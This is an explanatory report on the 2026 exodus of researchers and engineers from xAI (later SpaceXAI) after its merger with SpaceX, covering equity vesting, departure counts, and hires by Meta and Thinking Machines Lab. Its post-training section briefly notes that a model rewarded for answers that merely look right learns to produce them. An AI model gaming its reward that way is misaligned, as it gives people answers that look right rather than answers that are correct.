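# Where departing SpaceXAI researchers went: Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and other employers in 2026

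## xAI, its merger with SpaceX, and how AI researchers are paid

xAI was an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket maker SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, founded in 2023 with 11 other people. It made Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. That put it among the frontier labs, the few companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability then available. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In May the technology news site The Information reported that more than 50 of the lab's researchers and engineers had left since the purchase, at least 11 of them for Meta and seven for a start-up called Thinking Machines Lab. Such people take much of their pay in shares, and the merger changed what their shares were.

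### The merger

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. The purchase included the social network X, which had merged with xAI in March 2025. SpaceX and xAI were both private companies at the time of the purchase, and their combined value was $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). The usual breakdown, $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, comes from unnamed "people familiar with the matter" in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms when they announced the deal, according to *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

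SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares rather than cash. xAI's shareholders became SpaceX shareholders and, on Bloomberg's figures, held about a fifth of the combined company. In its filing, SpaceX describes the two companies as "entities under common control", since Musk controlled both, so the $250 billion price was not negotiated between independent parties. For an xAI engineer, that valuation existed only on paper until outside investors could trade the shares.

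Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk said the purpose of the deal was to put data centres in orbit. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that sceptics saw a simpler purpose, which was to help xAI find the enormous sums it needed for chips, electricity and buildings. The two explanations could both be true, and the financial accounts give some support to the second, since the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

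SpaceX listed on the stock exchange on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Its 1 June filing stated that no public market existed for its shares, so everyone in The Information's May count left a company whose shares they could not sell through a broker.

### Three names for one lab

On 6 May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that SpaceX's AI work would be called SpaceXAI (Ashraf, 2026, *SpaceXAI Takes Off*). A chart of executives that The Information updated the next day was still titled "SpaceX and xAI". According to the chart, every co-founder except Musk had left. The lab's X account did not switch to the new name until 6 July, which Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, treated as the official date of the change.

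The second change came on 10 October 2026, six days after Musk agreed to it on X. A user had asked him about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he replied: "Yes, we will make that change." He gave no timetable. Reuters, in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), linked this to President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 10 October Musk posted a screenshot of the company's account under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, with the handle @SpaceXSI, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. By the end of the month the company's terms of service also used the new name.

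This matters mostly when reading CVs and press reports. Two former engineers who worked in the same room and left in the same week may list different past employers, one xAI and the other SpaceXAI.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs and Thinking Machines Lab

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in 2025 to build its most advanced AI models. Alexandr Wang, who previously ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, leads the division. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that would outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Meta funds the division largely from advertising and has been publicly traded since 2012.

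Thinking Machines Lab (TML) is a far younger and smaller employer. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with the stated aim of making AI systems that people can understand better and adapt to their own purposes. TML is a private start-up, so the shares new employees receive have no stock-market price.

### Pre-training and post-training

Both companies were hiring people who know how to build large models, and that work falls into two main stages.

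Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. Engineers assemble a huge body of text, or of images, sound and video, and have the model predict it piece by piece. For text, the model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. A program compares the prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are billions or more, to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. This repeats on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. By the end, the model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world, but it still only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

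Post-training covers the later stages, which turn that raw model into a useful assistant or agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as fixing a program). Typically the team first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Much of the skill is in the scoring, because a model rewarded for answers that merely look right will learn to produce them.

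One job can cover both stages. SpaceXSI's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff* on the team behind Grok Imagine, the lab's image and video generator, includes "both pretraining and post-training phases", as well as selecting the data beforehand and running the finished model afterward. Applicants should have led studies that significantly improved a model's capabilities, which is experience that's hard to get outside a company that trains models.

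Few people have done this work at the largest scale, mainly because of the cost. At the end of 2025, xAI planned nearly two gigawatts of computing capacity around Memphis, Tennessee, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors. Only a handful of companies can spend that much, and none of them does a full-sized pre-training run every week. Teams test ideas on small models and extrapolate, but some problems appear only at full size. Training may become unstable after three weeks, for example, or a mixture of data that helped the small model may not help the large one. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier saved copy or continue. People learn to make that decision by working on large runs, and frontier labs publish little of what they learn.

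The size of the pool of such people can only be inferred. Quiroz-Gutierrez called it "extremely limited" when describing Musk's search for new staff in March 2026, but gave no number. Its size also depends on the task. Many more people can post-train a mid-sized model, which a university group or start-up can afford, than have directed a frontier pre-training run.

### Salary, shares and the one-year cliff

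The Grok Imagine job advertisement lists a base salary of $180,000 to $440,000 a year, plus equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Salary stops on the day an employee leaves, but a new employer can easily match it. The company promises shares at the start and hands them over gradually, so employees who leave give up those they haven't yet received, which makes leaving expensive.

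This gradual earning is called vesting. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that nothing vests in the first year, a quarter vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly portions. An employee who leaves keeps what has vested and forfeits the remainder.

Here is an invented example, which does not describe any real person or contract. An engineer joins a lab and receives a grant of 48,000 shares over four years, each worth $50, for a total of $2.4 million. Once the cliff has passed, the number vested is 48,000 × (months worked ÷ 48), or 1,000 shares for every month since the start. If the share price never moves, leaving at three different times gives these results:

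| Leaves after | Shares kept | Value kept | Shares forfeited | Value forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | $0 | 48,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 13 months | 13,000 | $650,000 | 35,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 30 months | 30,000 | $1,500,000 | 18,000 | $900,000 |

The engineer who leaves after 11 months gives up $600,000 that they would have received by staying a few more weeks. A rival that doesn't want to wait can replace that money with a $600,000 signing bonus, which may be a small expense for a large company compared with losing a candidate.

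If the share price rises to $150, the 18,000 shares still unvested after 30 months are worth $2.7 million, so a rival has to pay three times as much to replace them. But the 30,000 vested shares, which the engineer keeps either way, have also tripled in value, to $4.5 million. A rising share price gives people more reason to stay until their remaining shares vest, but their vested shares may make it easier to leave, since someone with $4.5 million can afford to take a risk elsewhere.

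Actual contracts vary. Companies often grant valued employees more shares each year so that they always have some left to vest. Some AI companies have shortened the cliff or dropped it. Others grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and an employee who leaves may have only a few months to find the money to use them. An outsider who knows only when someone joined and left can therefore only estimate what that person gave up.

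### Listed shares and private shares

A vested share in a listed company is close to money because it has a price every trading day and the owner can usually sell it within minutes, except during periods when company rules forbid staff to trade. The engineer in the example could sell 30,000 vested shares at $50 each for $1.5 million before tax.

At a private start-up, the same engineer might own shares worth $1.5 million on paper and still be unable to pay a deposit. The share price was set when investors last put money in, perhaps a year ago, and those investors often hold a class of share that gets paid first if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Employees generally hold ordinary shares, which are worth less. Many private companies also add a second vesting condition, so staff receive their shares only once the company lists or someone buys it.

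Companies usually get around this problem with a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy vested shares from staff at a set price. Suppose the engineer's employer sets the price at $80 a share and lets each person sell up to a fifth of their vested shares. The engineer sells 6,000 shares for $480,000 and has to keep the other 24,000 for now. The company chooses the date, the limit and who may take part. It can exclude former employees, which gives people a reason to stay until the next sale.

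In return, private shares offer room to grow. A start-up worth $10 billion has to reach $100 billion for its early employees' shares to be worth ten times as much, and several AI companies have grown about that much. A company already worth $1.5 trillion would have to reach $15 trillion. New investors' shares would dilute the start-up employee's gain, and most start-ups get nowhere near such growth, so the average result may well be worse than listed stock. A researcher choosing between Meta and TML on money alone was choosing between pay with a known value and a small but realistic chance of a much larger gain.

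SpaceX was preparing to go public just as people were leaving. The coming listing gave staff only a limited reason to stay, because employees who leave ordinarily keep their vested shares. An engineer who resigned in April could still profit from those shares after the June listing, unless the contract provided otherwise. Staying allowed employees to keep vesting the rest. It may also have given some a smaller benefit, the chance to buy shares at the offering price, since SpaceX reserved up to five percent of the shares in the offering for "certain employees" and other people its executives picked. Even those who stayed could not necessarily sell on the first day, because staff of a newly listed company commonly have to hold their shares for some months under a lock-up.

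## What The Information counted in May 2026

The Information reported on 14 May 2026 that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since the February acquisition, "through layoffs, firings and voluntary departures". They left in addition to Musk's 11 co-founders. The article, by Theo Wayt, appeared eight days after Musk announced the SpaceXAI name and four weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading. Only the headline and opening are available without a subscription. That free portion names Meta and Thinking Machines Lab as employers that hired from the lab, but doesn't give the number of people each hired.

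The wider public learned those numbers second-hand. The same evening, *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026) summarised the full article for Stocktwits, a social network for investors. It adds the count for each employer, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and an estimate of how many researchers the lab had before the merger.

| What the figure covers | Number | Period | Source |
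|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who left | More than 50 | Since the February acquisition | The Information |
| Hired by Meta | At least 11 | Since February | Ashraf |
| Hired by Thinking Machines Lab | At least 7 | Since February | Ashraf |
| Hired by Anthropic | At least 2 | "This year" | Ashraf |
| Researchers at the lab | About 200 | Late 2025 | Ashraf |

### Where the total came from

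The Information attributes the total to "several people with knowledge of the moves" and does not name them. In *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, published in August 2025, Wayt used posts and profiles on LinkedIn and X to count at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023. A patient reader could have reproduced that count, but outsiders can't reproduce the May total because its sources are unnamed.

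Insiders would know about people the lab had dismissed who were still looking for work. A count from profiles would tend to miss them, because people often update a profile only when they start a new job. But each insider probably knew some teams better than others, which may be why the total is a minimum. Adding up several people's recollections also risks counting someone twice unless the reporter collects names.

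Few of the names are public. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 February that several members of the technical staff had announced their departures in the previous week, and named one of them, Hang Gao. Those announcements came just after the acquisition, so Gao and the others are probably among the 50 people Wayt counted.

Four of the 11 co-founders left before SpaceX bought the company: Kyle Kosic in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin in 2025, and Greg Yang in January 2026. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba followed in the second week of February, and by 28 March The Next Web (2026) described all 11 as gone. Adding the seven who left after the acquisition brings the number of departures in that period to more than 57. Adding all 11 would give more than 61, but that total would include Kosic, who went to OpenAI about a year and a half before the acquisition.

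Even the co-founders' departure dates are not entirely certain. Fortune reports that Szegedy left in February 2025, while Wayt gives May of that year. Such a gap can arise when one reporter uses the last day of work and another uses the date of the public announcement. It doesn't affect Szegedy's place in the count, but a similar gap would determine whether an engineer who resigned in late January 2026 was included in the 50.

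### The share that went to three employers

Meta, Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic together hired at least 20 people, which is 40% of the minimum of 50 departures. The true share could be higher or lower because both counts are minimums. If 70 people had left and the three companies had hired only 20 of them, the share would be 29%. If 51 had left and the three had hired 28, it would be 55%.

The periods also differ slightly. Ashraf gives the Anthropic figure for "this year", which includes January, before the acquisition. Excluding Anthropic leaves at least 18 hires by Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, or 36% of 50. That comparison is also flawed, because the 50 are counted by when they left the lab and the 18 by when their new employer hired them. Someone who resigned in December 2025 and joined Meta in March would be among Meta's 11 but not among the 50.

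It is also unclear whether the employers' totals include co-founders, whom Wayt left out of the 50. If they do, some of the 20 are not among the 50, and the share is lower.

The two employers in Wayt's headline were the largest known destinations, but quite possibly most of the people who left joined neither. If the minimums are exact, that number is about 30. According to Ashraf, several former employees joined other frontier labs or started companies. Others may have had no new job by mid-May, or none that Wayt's sources knew about.

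### Did the lab lose a quarter of its researchers?

Dividing the 50 departures by the 200 researchers in the May figures doesn't give the lab's attrition rate, although the result is 25%. An attrition rate normally divides the number of people who left during a period by the average number employed over that period, and counts the same kind of employee in both numbers. The 200 is not an average for the period in which the 50 people left, and the two figures don't count the same kind of employee.

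The 50 who left are researchers and engineers, while the 200 are researchers. Frontier labs distinguish between the two jobs in different ways, and some hardly distinguish between them at all, so the mismatch could be small or large. If 20 of the 50 were engineers whom the lab did not count among its 200 researchers, then 30 researchers left, a rate of 15%. If the 200 included everyone who built models, whatever their title, the rate would be at least about 25%.

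New hires also affect how much the lab shrank. The figure of 200 dates from late 2025, and the May report doesn't say how many researchers remained. If a lab of 200 lost 50 of those researchers and hired 30 others, it would lose a quarter of its original staff but shrink by only a tenth. xAI had been hiring quickly before the merger. Wayt found at least 19 researchers and engineers who had joined from Google alone in the first seven and a half months of 2025. It is doubtful that the lab kept up that pace in 2026, given what SpaceX later told investors about recruitment.

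The 25% also includes dismissals. Companies usually report voluntary attrition separately because it shows how many people wanted to leave. If a manager cuts a team from ten people to five, the team has 50% attrition even if nobody wanted to go.

The 25% is a share of the people who design and train the models, not of everyone who worked on Grok. The lab's human data team alone includes hundreds of experts who train the chatbot in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Losing 50 people from the whole workforce would be unremarkable, but losing them from the much smaller group of model developers in 101 days is serious, even if the true rate was nearer 15% than 25%. At a constant pace, 25% in 101 days would be about 90% in a year, but there is little reason to expect a constant pace, since layoffs come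 in batches and Musk had reorganised the lab in February.

### Why the count does not measure poaching

Ashraf first writes that more than 50 people left "to join other tech firms", and the headline says they went to Meta. The next paragraph lists layoffs and firings among the causes. Only the second version matches what Wayt wrote, but people repeat the first, which presents a count of all departures as a count of people whom rivals poached.

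Poaching means recruiting someone whose employer wanted to keep them. The May numbers can't measure this, as two hypothetical labs show. At the first, 40 people resign and managers dismiss 10. Twenty of those who resign leave for offers from three rivals. At the second, 20 people resign and managers dismiss 30, and the same three rivals hire 20 of those dismissed. Both labs have 50 departures, including 20 to the same three competitors, but only the first lab lost those 20 people to poaching.

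SpaceXAI's 50 departures were presumably a mix of resignations and dismissals, but no published count separates them. Musk wrote on 11 February that he had "reorganized" the company to move faster and that this meant "parting ways with some people", according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026). But Ashraf describes Meta and Thinking Machines Lab as offering substantial pay packages, which suggests that they were bidding for people with other options. The heads of several Grok teams left in early May, and Wayt cites extreme overwork as a likely factor in the exits.

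The people involved have reasons to describe the same departure differently. An owner about to sell shares to the public would rather say the company dismissed staff than that they quit, while an engineer looking for work would rather say they resigned. Some exits are also hard to classify. For example, someone who hears that their team is about to shrink, calls a friend at Meta and resigns a week before the layoffs has left voluntarily, but it's not obvious that Meta poached them.

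### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX discussed staff turnover in its June share prospectus but did not say how many people had left. It wrote that the tight labour market had hurt its ability to recruit engineers, "particularly with respect to our AI segment", and that "continued turnover" might damage morale as it tried to expand that business. It also acknowledged that it had lost new employees to competitors before it benefited from training them. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and nearly every technology company warns about hiring. SpaceX's warning is more informative than most because it specifically mentions AI and describes the turnover as "continued".

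According to the same document, employees across SpaceX forfeited restricted stock units covering about 10.1 million Class A shares between 31 March and 11 May 2026. Departing staff probably contributed to that total. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share that the company delivers once the unit vests. The forfeited units were worth nearly $1.1 billion at $105.32 per share, the average price SpaceX paid to buy back some Class A shares during the same six weeks.

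Some of that total probably belonged to researchers in Wayt's count, because it includes the share plans that SpaceX took over from xAI. But it also covers people who left the rocket and satellite businesses, so it can't be converted into a number of AI researchers. It does give a sense of how much money people gave up when they left SpaceX that spring.

Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, wrote to the US securities regulator about omissions from SpaceX's prospectus. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported SOC's complaint that the prospectus mentioned neither the co-founders' exits nor Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that both might call for an impairment test, in which a company checks whether something it owns is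 still worth the amount in its accounts. That is a fair question if part of the $250 billion that SpaceX paid was for a team and much of that team has gone. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and was not neutral, having already warned investors about the company's governance. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and the regulator declined to comment on a specific company.

### The November layoffs

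The next figure of similar size came in November 2026, six months after Wayt's. The lab, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off around 60 people within about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They had worked on the image and video generator Grok Imagine. A Chinese news outlet relayed the report on 13 November, and 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) adds that only a few employees stayed to keep the product running. The tool remained available but no longer had a dedicated development team.

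One week of layoffs removed about as many people as Wayt had counted leaving over more than three months. The two groups should not overlap, except for anyone who left and came back, since the people laid off in November were still at the lab after May. Together with the seven co-founders, they bring the reported departures since the acquisition to roughly 117 or more. That total excludes anyone who left between mid-May and early November, and the 60 may include designers and product staff as well as researchers and engineers.

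## The teams that lost their leaders: pre-training, coding, world models and voice

Several of the people who left the lab between February and May 2026 ran the teams that built Grok. Musk had only just reorganised those teams. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that on 11 February he told staff xAI would work in four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents would run. Grok also depended on the pre-training team, which makes the underlying models. That team shrank to a handful of people that spring.

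### Pre-training

Co-founder Manuel Kroiss led pre-training until March, when he told people he was leaving, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Juntang Zhuang, who also led the team, left after him, and the team then reportedly had a handful of people. No new employer is publicly known for either of them.

A pre-training team chooses and filters the data, designs the network, tests both on small models and then monitors the full run. Mistakes are expensive at xAI's scale. Its Colossus supercomputer has more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web. A fault that ruins one day of a run on 200,000 chips wastes 4.8 million chip-hours, or $9.6 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

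Losing such a team does little harm to Grok at first, because the lab can keep running the current model and improve it through post-training with hardly any pre-training staff. The doubts were about the next generation of models. Post-training mostly brings out abilities a model acquired in pre-training, so a lab that can't train a stronger base model will eventually fall behind. The people who remain can read the code for the last run, but it may not record which other settings the team tried or why those settings failed.

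Still, a few good people may be able to do a lot. In *Why Video Agent models are next*, a Latent Space podcast interview from 1 June 2026, Ethan He, who worked on Grok Imagine, said that a few engineers built the lab's first video model in three months, starting with no video data and no model. SpaceXAI also had plenty of chips, and he said that chips rather than programmers may again be the limit, because coding assistants now let a researcher build in hours what used to take weeks.

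But Ethan He had already spent about a year building Cosmos, a video model at the chipmaker Nvidia, and he credited that experience for some of the speed at xAI. Whether anyone left on the pre-training team had directed a large training run therefore matters more than how many people remain.

On 8 July SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, were about to launch their first joint model, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. They meant it to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model is weak evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the spring departures. The launch report came only 102 days after the news of Kroiss's exit, so the model could be built on a pre-training run that began while he was still there, and Cursor contributed its own engineers.

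### Images, video and world models

Hang Gao left the image and video team in February. In a farewell post reproduced in LatestLY's *xAI Exodus* (2026), Gao described working on Grok Imagine's video models from version 0.9, the first release, to version 1.0, which had recently topped several leaderboards. Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, announced on 12 March that he had left. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) named Haotian Liu, who worked closely with Zhang, as another departure. Neither Zhang's nor Liu's next employer is public.

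Ethan He left in May. By then he was leading a small team on a world model, an AI system that predicts how a scene or environment will develop. His team wanted the model to generate video that responds to the user in real time and stays consistent over a long stretch, whereas an ordinary video generator produces a clip and stops. If a player turns left in a generated room and then turns back, the same table should still be there.

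That is hard because the model has to remember what it has already shown. Models process video as tokens, small chunks of data, and Ethan He told Latent Space that five seconds of video in Cosmos took 50,000 to 60,000 of them. At that rate, ten minutes would take six to seven million, far more than most models can handle at once. His group had released two Grok Imagine features that partly solve the problem. Video extension lets the model use earlier clips when it generates the next one, so a character's voice doesn't change between them. The other feature lets a user supply up to seven images of people, objects or places for the model to copy. He called that an intermediate solution because he thought the model should learn to find the relevant part of its history itself.

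The lab lost the leader of a research project that was still some way from its goal. He said he would announce his next step soon, but his next employer is not publicly known.

The team still had people who could build Grok Imagine's models a month after Ethan He left. *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a mid-June 凤凰网 article on Chinese engineers at the lab, listed Ze Liu, who shared responsibility for Grok Imagine's video generation, and Long Zhao, a core contributor to version 1.0, among those still there.

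### Coding and voice

The leaders of the coding and voice teams also left in May. There is little public information about their names or next employers, so it is unclear whether either went to Meta or Thinking Machines Lab.

In March, Musk conceded that the lab's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, The Next Web reported. People familiar with the matter said that some xAI employees were using Claude instead of Grok to write code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), and some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work.

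This was awkward for the model's development as well as commercially. Engineers who build a coding model usually test it on their own work and report problems, so the team loses some of its best testers if they prefer a competitor's tool.

The coding team had already changed leaders before May. 凤凰网 names Guodong Zhang and another co-founder, Zihang Dai, as early leaders of Grok Code and Grok Imagine, and both had left by the end of March. Whoever ran coding in May had therefore inherited a product that Musk had publicly called a failure. That could have led the person to resign or Musk to replace them, but no public source establishes which happened.

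Voice is a different case because users liked the product. The host of the Latent Space interview, who used Grok Voice in his Tesla, thought it handled interruptions better than Google's Gemini. That is one customer's opinion, but interruptions are hard to handle because the system has only a fraction of a second to distinguish a user cutting in from a cough. The team's leader left despite the good reviews. Some knowledge stayed, since Ze Liu had worked on pre-training for the voice mode as well as on video.

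### Musk's account: the company pushed some people out

Musk maintains that some of the exits in the February reorganisation were his decision, according to Field's *Two more xAI co-founders are among those leaving after the SpaceX merger* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk has also said some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. Particle.news' *xAI’s Last Original Cofounder Leaves as Musk Rebuilds Under SpaceX* partly supports his account, since it describes cuts to parts of Grok Imagine and Macrohard and the departure of dozens of employees.

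The Next Web interprets the same events in the opposite way, arguing that every co-founder chose to leave when the company had plenty of money and chips, and that the lab's problems were therefore organisational. This is reasonable if they all did choose to leave. But the argument doesn't account for Musk's claim that he pushed some people out, and a person who resigns during an argument with the owner hasn't chosen entirely freely.

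A February column in The Information said that when Musk focuses on a problem, people leave because he fires them or "makes their lives so miserable they quit". It also mentioned his dissatisfaction with Grok's progress and correctly predicted that more senior staff would leave. The column's explanation is probably the most realistic one for the team leaders. Zhang announced his own departure on the day Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". An outsider can't tell whether Zhang left because of that judgement or Musk wrote it because Zhang was leaving.

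Farewell posts don't help much, because people who may need a reference tend to be polite. Some are jokes. LatestLY reprinted one as a real resignation, although its writer complained about the food at xAI and promised to start a "foundational food company".

### Hours and deadlines

*Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* reported that Mike Liberatore, xAI's finance chief, left for OpenAI after 102 days of what he called "120+ hour weeks", or more than 17 hours a day, seven days a week. Greg Yang, the co-founder who stepped down in January with Lyme disease, wrote that he had "pushed [himself] hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported. His belief about the cause is not a medical finding. Both men left before the SpaceX purchase, so their accounts show that the overwork cited in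 the May report was not new.

Long hours alone can't explain the timing of the exits. People had accepted those hours since 2023, when xAI was a young company with a famous team and a rapidly rising valuation. By the spring of 2026, much of that team had left and Musk wanted even more speed. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said at the February meeting. The same workload may be harder to bear after a manager has left and a project has changed direction.

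Another reported complaint is that training deadlines led people to cut corners. Ethan He did not make that complaint, but he told Latent Space how the lab set its deadlines. The team estimated how fast it could collect the data, how long each round of training would take and how much extra chips would help, then worked out the fewest days in which it could do the job, which left little room for problems.

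He also said that many of the improvements came from finding small bugs in the data and training code, and that these fixes raised quality the most. People tend to skip that work when they are late. But he thought the lab's fast infrastructure left more room for error because it allowed more attempts per day. Both points can be true on different teams, since a video model that trains quickly can be retrained after a mistake, while a pre-training run that takes months may carry the mistake to the end.

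He called the work stressful and compared it to a marathon that requires good health and a regular schedule, but he didn't give exhaustion as his reason for leaving.

### Doubts about the lab's direction

Ethan He said he left to do research on language models in ways he could not at xAI, and that companies' priorities, including xAI's, "can change very fast". His work on Grok Imagine had convinced him that most of the recent progress in video came from language models. A video generator takes instructions literally, so if the user types only "a cat", it may show a motionless cat on a white background. A larger language model therefore rewrites the request as a detailed description first, and he thought much of the apparent visual intelligence came from that step. This belief gave him good reason to change fields whatever the working conditions. However, he was speaking publicly about a recent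 employer and may have left out less flattering reasons.

His account fits poorly with the claim that people left because they doubted the lab's ambition. He thought xAI's culture was underrated and listed "no goal is too ambitious" among its principles. Gao's farewell post likewise praised the team's "ambitious vision".

The people who did express disillusionment were anonymous. Two former employees told The Verge that the lab had neglected safety, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. One said that many colleagues disliked Grok's focus on sexual content. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The article also mentions frustration that Grok had failed to catch up with its rivals.

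These complaints are more about the lab's goals, and whether it was meeting them, than about its level of ambition. A researcher could admire the three-month video model and still object to what people used it for. But the interviews date from February, before most of the team leaders left, and nothing public connects Kroiss, Zhuang or Zhang with either complaint.

### The SpaceX listing

Some accounts suggest that people left because the merger had made them rich. TBPN Digest's *xAI reorganizes and loses half its founding team after SpaceX merger* (2026) claims that SpaceX offered executives cash as part of the deal. The digest, which summarises a talk show, is a weak source. It calls the co-founder Jimmy Ba "Jimmy Bhatt". SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, but such deals sometimes include a cash alternative for certain holders, so the claim could be true. Even if it is, an offer to executives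 would not explain why dozens of engineers left.

For most staff, the money depended on the June listing. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each, and they closed the first day at $160.95. More than 4,400 current and former employees became millionaires on paper, according to 凤凰网. Juan Hernandez, a former SpaceX welder, had kept 6,500 shares after leaving, worth $877,500 at the issue price and about $1.05 million at the close. The article says that departed xAI engineers may also have kept their shares.

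An engineer lost little by leaving shortly before the listing. Suppose she was vesting 1,000 SpaceX shares a month and had 18,000 still to vest. By resigning on 12 May instead of 12 June, she would give up 1,000 shares, worth $160,950 at the first day's close. She would forfeit the other 17,000 on either date.

Ethan He's case is harder to judge because he joined in mid-2025 and left in May 2026. If his contract had the usual one-year cliff, he would have kept either a quarter of his shares or none, depending on a difference of a few weeks in those dates.

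The incentive to stay also depends on the terms on which staff could sell their shares. A lock-up ordinarily stops former employees from selling as well as current ones, so it gives staff little reason to stay. A tender offer before the listing could have given them more reason if only current staff could take part. Leaving just after a tender offer would therefore be better evidence of cashing out than leaving just before a listing.

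The listing did make it more expensive to hire someone away. The hypothetical engineer's 18,000 unvested shares were worth $1.9 million at the average price of SpaceX's spring buybacks and $2.9 million at the first day's close. A competitor that wanted to make up her loss in full would have had to pay another $1 million. The 10.1 million share units that employees across SpaceX forfeited that spring would have been worth about $1.6 billion by the evening of 12 June.

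## Meta: at least 11 hires

Meta, which could easily afford that extra million dollars, hired at least 11 of the lab's former researchers and engineers, more than any other known employer. No public source identifies them, their teams at Meta or their managers.

In July, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) listed seven notable researchers and engineers whom MSL had hired since its first recruiting wave. Four came from Thinking Machines Lab and three from OpenAI. The list appeared eight weeks after the May count but included no one from SpaceXAI, possibly because Meta's hires from there are not well known.

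Well-known people are also easier to track. When the researcher Luke Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta in August 2026, an anonymous X account posted the news before any newsroom did, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Hobbyists watch the online profiles of people at frontier labs for job changes. An engineer who posts nothing and doesn't update their profile can change jobs without anyone outside noticing.

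Two people are publicly known to have moved from xAI to Meta before the SpaceX purchase, so they are not among the 11 who arrived after it. Ethan Knight moved in the summer of 2025. Chunyuan Li, who helped create the image-and-text model LLaVA, joined xAI in June 2025 and Meta a month later, according to *Chunyuan Li* on IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia and a weak source.

### The groups they could have joined

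Meta split MSL into four groups in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Alexandr Wang runs the TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), which trains the large language models. Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, heads products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani heads infrastructure. The fourth group, Meta's older research lab FAIR, develops new ideas for training large models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025).

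Former Grok developers could be useful in any of these groups. Someone from the pre-training team has relevant experience for the TBD Lab, but people who kept training runs going on Colossus would suit infrastructure equally well. Grok Imagine was both a consumer product and a research project, so its developers could fit either kind of team. A list of their old jobs therefore wouldn't show which group they work in now.

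It is just as unclear who manages these hires. Metz reports directly to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). But Metz co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Meta may well have placed less senior people lower in the organization.

### Eleven people in a division of thousands

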